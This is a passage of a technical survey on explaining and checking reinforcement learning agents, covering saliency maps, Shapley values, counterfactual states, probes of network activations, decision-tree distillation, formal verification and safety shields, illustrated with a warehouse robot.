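A patch can matter to the policy but have little to do with the action being explained. Puri and colleagues give a chess position in which White's best move is to trap two black pieces with a bishop. Removing White's queen makes every move worse, so the older methods mark the queen as important, although it plays no part in the trap.

Their method, SARFA, compares the chosen action with the alternatives. It first converts the Q-values into shares that add up to 1:

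P(s, a) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, a′)

The *specificity* of a feature is Δp, the amount by which the chosen action's share falls when the software hides the feature. The *relevance* is

K = 1 / (1 + D_KL)

where D_KL measures how far the other actions' shares have shifted relative to each other. K is 1 if they haven't shifted at all. The saliency is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low whenever either one is low:

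S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

Suppose the robot at the junction can also wait, and the Q-values are 11 for aisle A, 12 for aisle B and 10 for waiting. The robot chooses B, which has a softmax share of 0.67.

| Hidden part of the picture | New Q-values (A, B, wait) | Fall in Q(B) | SARFA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery gauge | 8, 9, 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Yellow tape | 11, 10, 10 | 2 | 0.62 |
| Parked forklift | 11, 12, 13 | 0 | 0.48 |

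An older method by Iyer and colleagues uses only the fall in the chosen action's Q-value, so it ranks the battery gauge first. SARFA gives the gauge a score of 0 because hiding it affects all three actions equally.

The forklift is harder to judge. Hiding it makes waiting more attractive and leaves the appeal of B unchanged, so SARFA lowers the forklift's score from 0.59 to 0.48. But if the supervisor asks why the robot entered B rather than waiting, the forklift is the answer. The score doesn't reflect this because SARFA's formula has no term for the foil (the alternative named in the question, here waiting).

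The scores also depend on the scale of the reward. If the designers divided every reward by 10, the robot would choose the same actions, but the tape's score would fall from 0.62 to about 0.09. Comparing patches within one map is therefore safer than comparing the scores of two robots trained on different rewards.

Puri and colleagues asked three expert players to mark the important pieces in 100 chess puzzles, and SARFA's maps matched the experts' choices better than the older maps. In a separate test, players solved 72% of puzzles with SARFA's maps and 57% without any map. These results suggest that the maps are useful for teaching chess, but they are weaker evidence about how the chess program chooses its moves, because it could find the same move by a calculation that no expert would recognise.

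### The tunnel that moved

People can read more into saliency maps than the maps establish about what an agent is doing. In the Atari game Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Good agents often open a tunnel through the wall of bricks, so that the ball gets behind it and destroys many bricks at once. Saliency maps highlight the area around the tunnel, so people naturally conclude that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels.

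Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) tested that conclusion in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*. They used a version of the game in which they could set the position of every object, and moved the bricks sideways so that the same tunnel appeared elsewhere. An agent that aims at tunnels should respond to the tunnel wherever it is. Instead, the bright area faded when the tunnel moved left and became stronger when it moved right. They also moved the paddle and the ball to the left, in case the paddle's position was responsible, but the original pattern still didn't return.

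The saliency maps may have correctly shown that the network was sensitive to those pixels in that position. The mistake was to conclude that it was responding to the tunnel itself. The agent may instead have learned something about the region of the screen where tunnels usually appeared.

A second experiment used Amidar, a game in which the player moves along a network of paths while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as bright on the saliency map as the player's figure, which suggested that the agent used the score to navigate. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, reset it at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, or made it count down from 3,000. The agent's performance fell by different amounts, but the brightness of the score hardly changed. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in brightness was at most 0.274, so an engineer could not have used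 the maps to tell the harmless changes from the damaging ones.

In a third experiment, researchers watching the game noticed that enemies seemed to become brighter as they came closer to the player. But when the researchers moved the enemies themselves, distance had almost no effect on brightness.

Few researchers had made such checks. Atrey and colleagues found 46 claims about agents in 11 papers that relied on saliency maps. In 40 of them, the researchers used the map to propose what the agent had learned, and only 3 came with further experimental evidence. Some claims were impossible to test, such as one that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues therefore call saliency maps exploratory. A map can suggest that the tape matters, but the engineer has to move the tape to test whether it does.

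They also object to how the software makes the maps. Blurring creates a picture that the game could never produce, and nothing in training determines how the network should respond to it. Moving the bricks also creates an unusual picture, but one that the game can render.

Cheng and colleagues describe a common test of whether a map is faithful, in which researchers hide the parts marked as important and check whether the agent's performance drops. The test would detect a map that marked only bare wall, but it would not have caught the mistake about the tunnel, because hiding the bright pixels may well lower the performance even of an agent that has no concept of tunnels.

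### Dividing an action among its inputs

Blurring one feature at a time can miss interchangeable features. If a robot can recognise aisle B by either the tape or a sign, blurring only one of them won't change what the robot does, so both would look irrelevant.

The *Shapley value*, the rule from game theory that one of the credit assignment methods used to divide a return among actions, avoids this by hiding features in every combination. For feature i out of n, it is

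φᵢ = Σ [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] × [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)]

The sum runs over every set C of features that doesn't contain i, and |C| is the number of features in the set. The function v(C) is the quantity to be explained, for example the probability of turning right, when the policy has access to only the features in C. The last bracket is the change in v from adding feature i to the set. The fraction weights each set so that the result is the average change over all the orders in which the features could be added. The values computed for all the features add up to the difference between v with every feature and v with none.

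Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, illustrate this with a car that follows road signs. Each sign shows an arrow and a distance. At the first junction the arrow points right and the distance is 10 miles, and the car turns right. With two features, both weights are ½, so the arrow's share is

φ(arrow) = ½ [v(arrow) − v(neither)] + ½ [v(both) − v(distance)]

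Suppose the car follows the arrow when it can see one and otherwise turns at random. The arrow's share is ½ (1 − 0.5) + ½ (1 − 0.5) = 0.5, and the distance's share is 0. A different car might recognise the junction from either the arrow or the distance, and turn at random only if both are hidden. The arrow's share is then ½ (1 − 0.5) + ½ (1 − 1) = 0.25, and the distance's share is also 0.25. Hiding one feature at a time would have given both features 0 for this second car.

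A feature can determine the action without affecting the result. At the first junction, both turns lead to the destination by equally long routes. The car receives a reward of −1 for each action and 10 on arrival, so its expected return is 8 whichever way it turns, and neither part of the sign contributes to the return. At the second junction, the arrow points left and a right turn takes the car off the map. A car that relies on the arrow has an expected return of 9 if it can see the arrow and 4 if it has to guess, so the arrow contributes 5 to the return.

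The supervisor therefore has to choose between an explanation of the action and an explanation of how well the robot does. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, found that earlier researchers had often explained the value function's forecast of the return instead. In one small grid world, the best move is north from every square, so an agent does equally well whether or not it knows its position. The Shapley value of the vertical coordinate in the bottom row is still −0.5 when calculated for the forecast, because learning that the agent is in that row lowers the expected return from 8.5 to 8. It is 0 when calculated for the return that the agent actually achieves.

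Some information makes an agent perform worse. In a simulated taxi task, the destination has a negative value as an input before the taxi picks up its passenger. If the agent receives the destination but not the passenger's location, it becomes more likely to drive to the destination without the passenger.

### Inputs that always appear together

The formula requires the policy's behaviour when some features are unknown, but a trained network needs a full set of inputs. Beechey and colleagues mainly fill the gap by averaging over the situations that the agent meets in practice and that match the known features. In the road example, the car meets only two signs, "right, 10 miles" and "left, 2 miles". The arrow can therefore be inferred from the distance, and each feature gets 0.25.

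That result would be the same if the network ignored the distance. The method measures how informative a feature is about the action, not whether the network uses it. In a warehouse where yellow tape has always lain beside the sign for aisle B, the method would credit the tape and the sign equally, even if the robot responded only to the tape.

The alternative is to fill in the unknown features independently, using values from other situations. A feature that the network ignores then always gets a score of 0. But this can create combinations that never occur, such as a sign for the first junction with the distance from the second, and the network's output for them may be meaningless. Beechey and colleagues therefore prefer the first approach, and add that large networks rarely ignore an input completely.

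For the robot, the choice depends on whether the new combination could occur. Tape at the wrong aisle is unfamiliar but possible, and the engineer wants to know how the robot would respond to it. Testing a case where two position sensors place the robot at opposite ends of the building isn't useful, because the robot can't be in both places.

### The cost of every combination

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires considering every possible set of features. Ten features have 1,024 possible sets, and 36 have about 69 billion. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, replace this calculation with two extra networks. One learns to predict what the policy would do on average with some features hidden, and the other learns to output the Shapley values directly.

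In a small code-breaking game with 8 features and 53 states, researchers could calculate the exact values, and the networks' average squared error fell below 0.01. They then trained the networks on larger versions, the largest with 36 features and at least 280 billion states. The amount of training needed hardly grew with the size of the game. Nobody can calculate the exact values for the largest versions, so the low final error there shows only that the second network agreed with the first.

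In one position from the largest version of the game, the recent guesses that narrowed down the code had the most influence, while a redundant early guess and the empty rows had little. A sensible player would use the board the same way, but Beechey and Şimşek warn against inferring too much from this. They also found a way to skip the first network, which roughly halves the training.

The method is still difficult to apply to a robot that receives continuous measurements, such as joint angles. It needs to know which situations the agent tends to meet, and in a continuous space almost no situation occurs twice. With thousands of inputs, the list of values would also be too long to read. Beechey and colleagues (2023) suggest dividing the credit among groups of features, for example one group for each sensor.

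### The smallest change that would alter the action

A *counterfactual state* is a version of the current situation, changed as little as possible, in which the policy would choose a different action. People often explain a detour in a similar way, by saying what would have prevented it. *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a warehouse robot that would have driven straight to its target if a worker hadn't been in the way.

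Suppose one of the robot's inputs is the share of recent trips through aisle A that met a queue. The robot takes aisle B when this share is 30%, but would take aisle A if the share were below 20%. A counterfactual state is therefore the same state with the share at 19%. It shows which input matters and, unlike a saliency map, how far that input would have to change to alter the robot's choice.

When the input is a camera image, the software has to draw the new situation. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) describes two networks that do this for game frames. The first is trained to compress a frame into a list of numbers that reveals as little as possible about the agent's action. The second redraws the frame from that list and the action probabilities. Changing the probabilities changes the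 drawing, and the differences should show what matters to the agent's choice.

One test of the drawings used a faulty Space Invaders agent that couldn't see its own ship. It scored about as well as a normal agent, and only 17 of 30 participants could identify it from videos of the two playing. In the drawings for the faulty agent, the ship never moved, because its position made no difference to the action. After seeing the drawings, 27 participants identified the faulty agent, and 18 also worked out what was wrong with it.

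A drawing may fail to change the agent's action as intended. Huber and colleagues tested this by feeding drawings back to the agents. Drawings made with the method of Olson and colleagues produced the intended action in only 17% to 28% of cases. Huber and colleagues' own method, which trains the drawing network directly on the intended action, reached 46% to 70%, so a user who trusted every drawing would still often be misled. The test was also artificial. These agents normally receive four consecutive frames, which show how things are moving, but the researchers gave them four copies of the same drawing.

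### States that cannot happen

A picture can look realistic and still show a situation that the rules of a game exclude. People rated Olson and colleagues' drawings as fairly realistic, at 4.00 on a scale from 1 to 6, compared with 4.97 for real frames. But one of the drawings, for a submarine game, showed two submarines, although the game only ever has one.

Using only real frames does not reliably solve this problem. Olson and colleagues searched 25 million recorded frames for those in which the agent acted differently, then chose the one closest to the current situation. Often that frame was still so different that it confused people. Of the 30 participants shown these frames, 19 identified the faulty agent from the videos, but only 14 did so after seeing the frames.

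A state may also be possible in general but unreachable from the current one. A robot that would have taken aisle A with a full battery can reach that state by charging, but if it would have done so from the middle of a shelf, no sequence of moves can put it there. *RACCER* (2023) therefore includes reachability among the properties of a good counterfactual state in reinforcement learning, along with how certain the outcome is when the environment behaves randomly.

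How much an impossible state matters depends on the explanation's purpose. The frozen ship exposed a faulty agent even though some of the drawings had visible errors. A supervisor who wants to know what to change in the warehouse, however, needs a state that the warehouse can reach. Few methods offer either kind of explanation. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that researchers had seldom applied counterfactual explanations to reinforcement learning, and Saulières still describes them as under-represented.

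### Finding information inside the network

All these methods treat the network as a black box. An engineer with access to the network can also record its *activations*, the numbers its units produce as it processes an input.

A *linear probe* tests whether the activations contain a particular piece of information. To look for "there is a forklift in aisle A", the engineer collects activations from many moments, labels each one according to whether a forklift was there, and fits a simple formula:

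p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ converts any number into a probability. Suppose a layer has two units with activations (3, 1), and the fitted probe has w = (2, −1) and b = −3. Then w · h + b = 6 − 1 − 3 = 2, and the probe's estimated probability of a forklift is σ(2) ≈ 0.88.

If the probe is accurate on new examples, the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it. Suppose the next layer scores aisle B by adding the first activation to twice the second, which gives 3 + 2 = 5. If the engineer changes the activations from (3, 1) to (1, 2), the probe's result falls to 2 − 2 − 3 = −3, a probability of only 0.05, but the score for aisle B stays at 1 + 4 = 5. The network contained information about the forklift that had no effect on its choice.

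Changing the activations in this way and watching the action is an *intervention*. It tests the inside of the network as moving the tape tests the input. If the action changes as predicted, the information affects the choice. If it doesn't, the network may not use the information or may hold a second copy elsewhere. A very large change can also push the activations far outside their normal range, where almost any change might alter the action.

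A probe can only find what the engineer thought to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* starts without labels. It is a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of many possible features, only a few of which are active at any one time. Its training minimises

|h − ĥ|² + λ Σ fᵢ

where ĥ is the reconstruction of the activations, the fᵢ are the strengths of the features (never negative), and λ sets the price of using them. Say λ is 0.1. A reconstruction with an error of 0.1 and a total feature strength of 5 costs 0.6. One with an error of 0.3 and a total strength of 2 costs 0.5, so training prefers the second, which is simpler but less accurate.

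The engineer then looks at the moments when a feature is active and gives it a name, such as "forklift ahead". That name can be as wrong as "tunnel" was in Breakout, and the same kind of test can check it. The part that the reconstruction leaves out may also include some of what the network computes. Cheng and colleagues describe a study in which Demircan and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to examine how a language model approximates Q-learning, though a language model is very different from a robot's controller.

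### Plans in a box-pushing game

The most detailed work on reinforcement learning agents concerns Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make a level unsolvable. In 2019, Guez and colleagues trained a network to play Sokoban. The network was recurrent, meaning it carries activations from one step to the next. They didn't give it the rules or a search procedure, but it solved more levels when it had extra time to compute before moving, as if it were planning.

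Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used linear probes to look for the plans. For each square on the board, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if at all. Another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The labels came from the moves the agent went on to make. The probes predicted these moves much better from the network's activations than from the picture of the board, so the network had computed information about the agent's future moves that was not easy to read from the input.

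The researchers then built levels with a short route and a long one. They used the probes' weights to write the long route into the activations, and the agent often took it. This shows that the stored plan influences the agent's moves, which a probe alone can't show. The plans also appeared during training at about the time the agent began to benefit from extra computing time.

*Planning in a Recurrent Neural Network that Plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) found similar plans in a network with 1.29 million parameters, and showed that changing the network's activations could also redirect the agent. In difficult positions, the agent sometimes walked in circles, which gave it extra steps to compute before it pushed a box. A warehouse supervisor who saw a robot do this would probably report it as broken, and penalizing the robot for wasted steps might make it worse at its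 job.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque and colleagues worked out part of how the network plans a route. Different groups of units represent different directions of movement. The network extends paths forwards from a box and backwards from a target, and where two paths compete, the one with the stronger activations survives. This comes close to explaining why the network takes one route rather than another.

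### A maze and a chessboard

A policy's internal goals can be as important as its internal plans. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a simulated mouse that had learned to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes ignored it and went to the corner, like the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin.

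The researchers found eleven channels, or groups of units, that tracked the position of the cheese. By changing those activations, they could send the mouse towards a place with no cheese. The control was only partial, because the network held the same information in several places and also tended to steer the mouse towards the corner. An engineer looking for the network's goal would not have found a single one.

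An agent's failure to go to an object does not show that its network lacks a representation of that object. The maze network had such a representation, and its influence on the mouse depended on the situation. This is relevant to the disagreement about whether CoinRun agents represent the coin.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for ideas that people don't already have. They searched the activations of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, for directions that distinguished the moves it chose from weaker alternatives. They kept only ideas that another program could learn from examples and that seemed to be missing from human games. Then they showed four grandmasters positions that illustrated the ideas, along with AlphaZero's moves. All four did better on new positions of the same kind than they had beforehand.

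Four players are a small sample, and some of the improvement may have come from practice with the program's style. The grandmasters also did not need to put the ideas into words, so they could learn to find the moves without being able to explain them. That would not satisfy a supervisor who wants a reason.

### From a game board to a warehouse

None of these studies involved a physical robot, but much of the procedure would transfer to one. A warehouse's logs record where each robot went next, so they already contain the labels for a probe that predicts a robot's route. An engineer could train the probe on one month of logs and test it on another. If the probe predicted a turn into a blocked aisle, the fleet's software might have time to react.

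The networks for Sokoban and the maze process a picture of the whole board and keep its layout, so each activation's position corresponds to one square, which makes a plan easy to draw. A controller that receives joint angles, or images from a moving camera, has no such fixed correspondence, so the engineer would have to decide what a plan looks like before searching for one. Large robot models that combine images, language and movement present further difficulties.

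Sokoban is also fully visible and deterministic. In a warehouse, a robot may plan to use aisle A but take another route when a forklift appears. A probe that predicted aisle A would have identified the original plan correctly, even though the robot didn't follow it. To check whether the forklift or a bad probe explains the mismatch, the engineer would have to replay the same moment in a simulator without the forklift.

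For the robot at the junction, the engineer could look for the direction in its activations that represents the tape, remove that direction, and see whether the robot still enters aisle B. If it takes aisle A, the tape was at least part of the reason it chose B. If it still takes B, the network may hold a second copy of the information, as the maze network did, and lifting the tape off the floor would be a better test.

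## Replacing the network with rules that can be read and checked

Searching a network for a response to yellow tape is slow, and the search may miss a second copy of the information. An engineer can avoid this search by giving the robot a policy that people can read. A common form is the *decision tree*, a series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs that ends in an action. The rule "take aisle B if more than 20% of recent trips through A met a queue" is a small tree with one question and two possible actions. Each question or final action is a *node*, and the final actions are *leaves*, so this tree has three nodes, two of them leaves.

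### Two routes to a readable policy

Engineers can train a decision tree directly by trial and error, or train a network and then fit a tree that imitates it. A policy that imitates the network is called a *surrogate policy*, and making one is called *distillation*. Saulières counts 54 works that learn a readable policy directly and 34 that use a surrogate, half of which are decision trees.

Training a tree directly is difficult because, unlike a network, a tree can't improve by tiny adjustments. A question is about either the queue or the battery, with nothing in between. Changing the first question also changes where the robot goes, and so which situations the later questions have to handle. According to *SPOT* (2025), which presents a method for training trees of limited size, this is why a fixed set of recorded examples isn't enough to find the best tree.

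In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) tried an older direct method on cart-pole, a simulated cart that has to balance a pole. After 200,000 practice runs, the method scored 104.3 out of 200, while a three-node decision tree distilled from a network scored 200.

*Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021), which learns a tree directly instead of distilling one from a network, points out that a distilled tree performs poorly when it can't imitate the network well. A different tree might still perform well with a strategy the network never used.

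If engineers replace the network with the tree, the tree's rules determine every action the robot takes. But if the network still controls the robot and the tree only explains it, those rules may be plausible but unfaithful to how the network chooses actions.

### VIPER, step by step

Bastani and colleagues called their distillation method VIPER. It works as follows:

1. A trained network, the *teacher*, drives the robot, and the software records each state along with the teacher's action.
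2. The software draws a training set from the records, choosing a state more often if a mistake there could be costly.
3. A standard algorithm fits a decision tree to this training set.
4. The tree drives the robot. For each state it reaches, the software records what the teacher would have done there, adds this to the earlier records and returns to step 2.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, the software keeps the tree that performed best in tests.

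Step 4 is necessary because a tree makes mistakes that take it to places the teacher never visits. If the teacher always keeps to the middle of the aisle, its trips contain no examples of steering away from a rack. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) confirmed on simple control tasks and simulated robots that imitating only the teacher's trips works less well.

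The weight in step 2 is

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

where V(s) is the return expected if the teacher keeps driving, and the second term is the Q-value of the worst available action. At the junction, the weight is 12 − 11 = 1. For the robot about to meet another in a narrow aisle, where braking was worth +10 and carrying on −40, it is 50.

Suppose there are 1,000 records and the tree can contain only one test. In 950 records, the teacher follows its usual route through aisle B. In 40, a lamp shows that aisle A is clear, and the teacher takes A, which is then worth 14 instead of 12. In the last 10, another robot is approaching and the teacher brakes.

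| The tree's only question | Mistakes | Agreement with the teacher | Cost of the mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the lamp lit? | 10 | 99% | 10 × 50 = 500 |
| Is a robot approaching? | 40 | 96% | 40 × 2 = 80 |

A method that only counts mistakes would select the question about the lamp and produce a robot that never brakes. With its weights, VIPER selects the question about the approaching robot, even though the resulting tree agrees with the teacher less often.

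Bastani and colleagues prove that agreement can mislead even more than this, because a policy that agrees with the teacher more often can earn less. In their example, an agent must move left along a row of squares and turn off at one square to reach the largest prize. A policy that always goes left disagrees with the teacher only at that square but earns nothing, while one that always goes right disagrees almost everywhere but finds another prize nearly as large.

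The weight is only a rough guide to how harmful a mistake would be. It is based on the worst possible action, so a state where the robot could drive into a wall gets a high weight even if no tree would ever make it do so. If a teacher has no Q-values, VIPER uses the logarithms of the teacher's action probabilities. These measure how unlikely the teacher is to take an action, which may differ from how much harm the action would do.

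### How well the trees perform

Bastani and colleagues wanted policies that they could check mathematically, so they tried to keep the trees small. In the video game Pong, VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes for a perfect score, while the same procedure without the weights needed 7,967. But *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that VIPER's trees are not the best possible for their size.

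In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) distilled ten trained networks into trees with at most 1,024 leaves (2,047 nodes). The table combines some of their results with the original ones.

| Task | Size of tree | Tree's score | Network's score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 3 nodes | 200 | 200 | Bastani and colleagues |
| Pong | 769 nodes | 21 | 21 | Bastani and colleagues |
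| Half-cheetah (running robot) | 9,757 nodes | 4,014 | 4,189 | Bastani and colleagues |
| Half-cheetah | Up to 1,024 leaves | 5,023 | 8,898 | Ringer and Tokic |
| Walker2d (two-legged robot) | Up to 1,024 leaves | 1,815 | 3,917 | Ringer and Tokic |
| Lunar lander | Up to 1,024 leaves | 233 | 149 | Ringer and Tokic |

A tree can match the network on simple tasks, but on the simulated robots the trees were either huge or much worse than their teachers. The lunar lander tree beat its teacher, possibly because the network had fitted quirks of its training that the simpler tree did not reproduce. The two half-cheetah trees had different teachers, so their scores are comparable only within a row.

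Ringer and Tokic then pruned the trees by removing the branches that the policy visits least. Their method restores any branch whose removal lowers the score too much, because some rarely visited branches are crucial. On a version of the lunar lander task, the score fell from 236.5 with 1,024 leaves to 137.9 with 116, then rose to 206.4 with 32. Scores varied so much between landings that part of this pattern may be chance. Still, the tree with 32 leaves kept about 78% of the network's score and was small enough for a person to read in full.

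Kohler and colleagues distilled networks into about 40,000 smaller policies, including decision trees, weighted sums and very small networks. No form was best on every task. A tree gave the best compromise between score and simplicity for Pong, while a small network did for lunar lander. None of the small policies solved Seaquest, a submarine game with 180 inputs.

### Programs and rule lists

A readable policy can also be an ordered list of rules. The junction robot's list might have three rules: if another robot is approaching, brake; otherwise, if more than 20% of recent trips through A met a queue, take B; otherwise, take A. The robot follows the first rule that applies, so each rule depends on the ones above it. If the first two were swapped, the robot could enter aisle B without braking for an approaching robot.

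A program can apply rules and also do arithmetic. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) trained a network to drive a simulated racing car, then searched for a short program that behaved similarly. The programs were readable, and could drive more smoothly than the networks and transfer more easily to environments not used in training. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) turns decision trees into program code that engineers can read and correct by hand.

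A short program isn't always easy to understand. Kohler and colleagues print one that controls a car that must rock back and forth to climb a hill. The program calculates three sums, one of which is 0.969 × position − 30.830 × velocity + 0.575, and takes the action with the highest sum. A reader can calculate the next action from these formulas, but it's hard to see the strategy in them.

### When a tree is too big to explain anything

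A person can explain one of a decision tree's actions by reading only the questions on the path to it, but has to read the whole tree to understand the policy. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, trained simulated drones to search a grid together and distilled each drone's network into a tree. A single decision takes at most 15 questions, but each tree contains about 1,800. To audit the drones, Farooq and Iqbal recommend extracting parts of 8 to 15 nodes that lead to likely collisions, which would leave an auditor knowing little about the rest of the tree.

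It is also uncertain whether people find one policy easier to read than another. As substitutes for human effort, Kohler and colleagues measured how long a computer takes to choose an action and how many bytes the written-out policy occupies. Trees did better on time, but small networks sometimes did better on size. Ringer and Tokic counted leaves instead. Neither group tested its measure on people.

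The features a decision tree tests matter as much as the number of tests. A tree that reads a camera image directly would test whether pixel 4,117 is brighter than 0.31, which explains nothing. Bastani and colleagues therefore gave the Pong tree the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle. Farooq and Iqbal's trees matched the networks in only 78.2% of cases when they used the drones' 14 raw measurements. With 50 designed features, such as the distance to the nearest target, agreement rose to 97.9%.

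The features limit what the explanation can contain, as the labels do in reward decomposition. A tree with no feature for yellow tape may imitate the robot well but show queues as the reason for every detour.

### One step in a hundred

An agreement of 99% sounds close to perfect, but a robot makes many decisions on each trip. If the disagreements are independent of each other, the chance that the tree and the network agree on all of 100 steps is

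0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

So the tree gives the wrong action at least once on about 63% of such trips. At the drones' 97.9% agreement rate, the chance of at least one disagreement in 100 steps is about 88%.

Disagreements between the rules and the network tend to cluster. In Farooq and Iqbal's study, 68% occurred where a drone had at least three others within communication range, and only 7% where a drone was close to colliding with another. There may therefore be no disagreements in a quiet aisle for days but many in a row at a crowded crossing. The average disagreement rate would mislead a supervisor who mostly wants explanations for the crowded crossing.

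Even high agreement may not mean similar behaviour. Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, describe a 100-leaf tree that chose the same action as its network in 78.3% of test states, and one of the network's top three actions in 99.9%. If those three actions are nearly equally good, the tree may control the grid well even though it mispredicts the network's choice in about a fifth of states. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026), a cart-pole tree closely tracked its network on recorded states, but when it controlled the cart, it kept the pole up by jerking the force rapidly from side to side, which the network did not do.

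Farooq and Iqbal also tried to calculate how far the network's risk could exceed the tree's. In the worst case, every disagreement causes a collision, so the limit is the tree's risk plus the number of steps times the rate of disagreement:

0.003 + 200 × 0.021 ≈ 4.2

This limit is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. Running the networks for 10,000 episodes instead gave a collision risk of 0.2%, compared with 0.3% for the trees. The success rates differed more, with the trees capturing all the targets in 43.8% of episodes and the networks in 48.2%.

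### Proving that a policy is safe

A supervisor may not need to know why a robot turns left if someone can prove that it will never hit a person. *Formal verification* is a mathematical check that a policy obeys a rule in every situation of a certain kind, including untested ones.

Bastani and colleagues used verification software to check a 31-node decision tree that had been trained to imitate a neural network playing a simplified version of Pong. The tree had a perfect score in 50 test games, but the software found that it could lose if the ball started near the edge of the screen, because the paddle could swing back and forth and miss it. The researchers added one question to the top of the tree, and the software then proved in under five seconds that the tree would never lose. The original network handled that ball correctly, so the fault was only in the tree. The network may have had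 other faults, but the researchers could not check for them.

The proof relied on exact equations for the ball's movement. For a version of cart-pole, the researchers used simplified physics and could prove only that the pole stays up for the first ten steps.

Software can also verify networks directly. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, define the simplest task as looking for a violation:

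∃ x ∈ X such that f(x) ∈ Y

X is a set of possible inputs, f is the policy and Y is the set of forbidden outputs. Suppose a robot's sensor detects an obstacle 40 centimetres ahead, with an error of up to 2 centimetres. X contains every reading between 38 and 42 centimetres, and Y contains every output that makes the robot drive forward. If the software finds no x in X for which f(x) is in Y, the policy will not make the robot drive forward at any of those readings.

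This check covers a single decision. A robot that is already moving too fast may hit the obstacle even if it correctly stops driving forward. To rule that out, the software has to follow every possible trip, which requires a model of the warehouse and far more computation. Even the single-step problem is NP-hard, so in practice the time needed can grow exponentially with the size of the network. In Bastani and colleagues' comparison on Pong, checking how much the inputs could change without altering the action took under 3 seconds per state for the tree and between 12 and 649 seconds for a network, with one network check still unfinished after an hour.

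According to Marzari and colleagues, policies with a memory and teams of agents remain open problems, and most methods assume that engineers know how the environment behaves. Farooq and Iqbal verified their drones in pairs, which took 52 minutes for a team of five. The trees met 16 of 18 requirements, but the software estimated the other drones' behaviour from samples, and Farooq and Iqbal don't present the results as strict guarantees.

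Someone also has to specify the rules that a policy is checked against, and Kohler and colleagues describe designing checks that cover every risk as an open problem. For example, a robot that follows yellow tape into the wrong aisle may not violate any safety rule, and a robot that never leaves its dock can satisfy most safety rules without doing any work.

### Shields that block unsafe actions

Engineers can also leave the policy unverified and check each action before the robot carries it out. A *shield* is a program that blocks any action that could lead to a violation of a safety rule. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) build a shield from the rule and a simplified model of the environment. Before the robot starts, the software works out every state from which the controller can keep to the rule, whatever the environment does within the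 limits of the model. The shield then permits only actions certain to lead to one of those states.

In one example, a shield keeps the water in a tank below 100 litres. An open valve lets in up to 2 litres a second and must stay open for at least three seconds, during which there may be no outflow. Opening the valve at 94 litres could therefore add 6 litres and fill the tank to 100, so the shield forbids opening it above 93 litres. A warehouse shield would make a robot brake early for the same reason.

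The shield can offer the policy a list of safe actions or replace an unsafe action after the policy has chosen it. In one experiment, a simulated car with a shield never crashed and learned faster than a car without one, which was still crashing at the end of training. If the shield always replaces unsafe actions, the policy may never learn to avoid them, so the shield has to stay on after training.

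High reward does not guarantee the safety that a shield provides. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent without a shield earned a reasonable reward on a slippery path beside lava but kept falling into the lava throughout training.

The guarantee holds only if the model is right. If a floor is wetter than the model assumes, a robot may slide past the shield's predicted stopping point. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reduces this problem by estimating a range for each probability from experience and planning for the worst case in that range. Its guarantee holds with high confidence instead of certainty.

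Rules that allow a small risk are harder to enforce. A shield that blocks every action with any chance of a collision might block nearly everything, so many shields permit actions that increase the risk only slightly. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) shows that several such actions can together exceed the allowed risk. It also proves that no shield can always keep the risk within the limit without interfering with some policies that already stay within it.

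In a warehouse version of their example, a coin toss sends the robot into one of two aisles, reckless driving in either always causes a collision, and the collision risk must not exceed 50%. A policy that is reckless only in the first aisle meets this limit, but one that is reckless in both has a 100% risk. The shield can't distinguish the two policies when the robot drives recklessly in the first aisle, so it has to either block the acceptable one or permit the unacceptable one.

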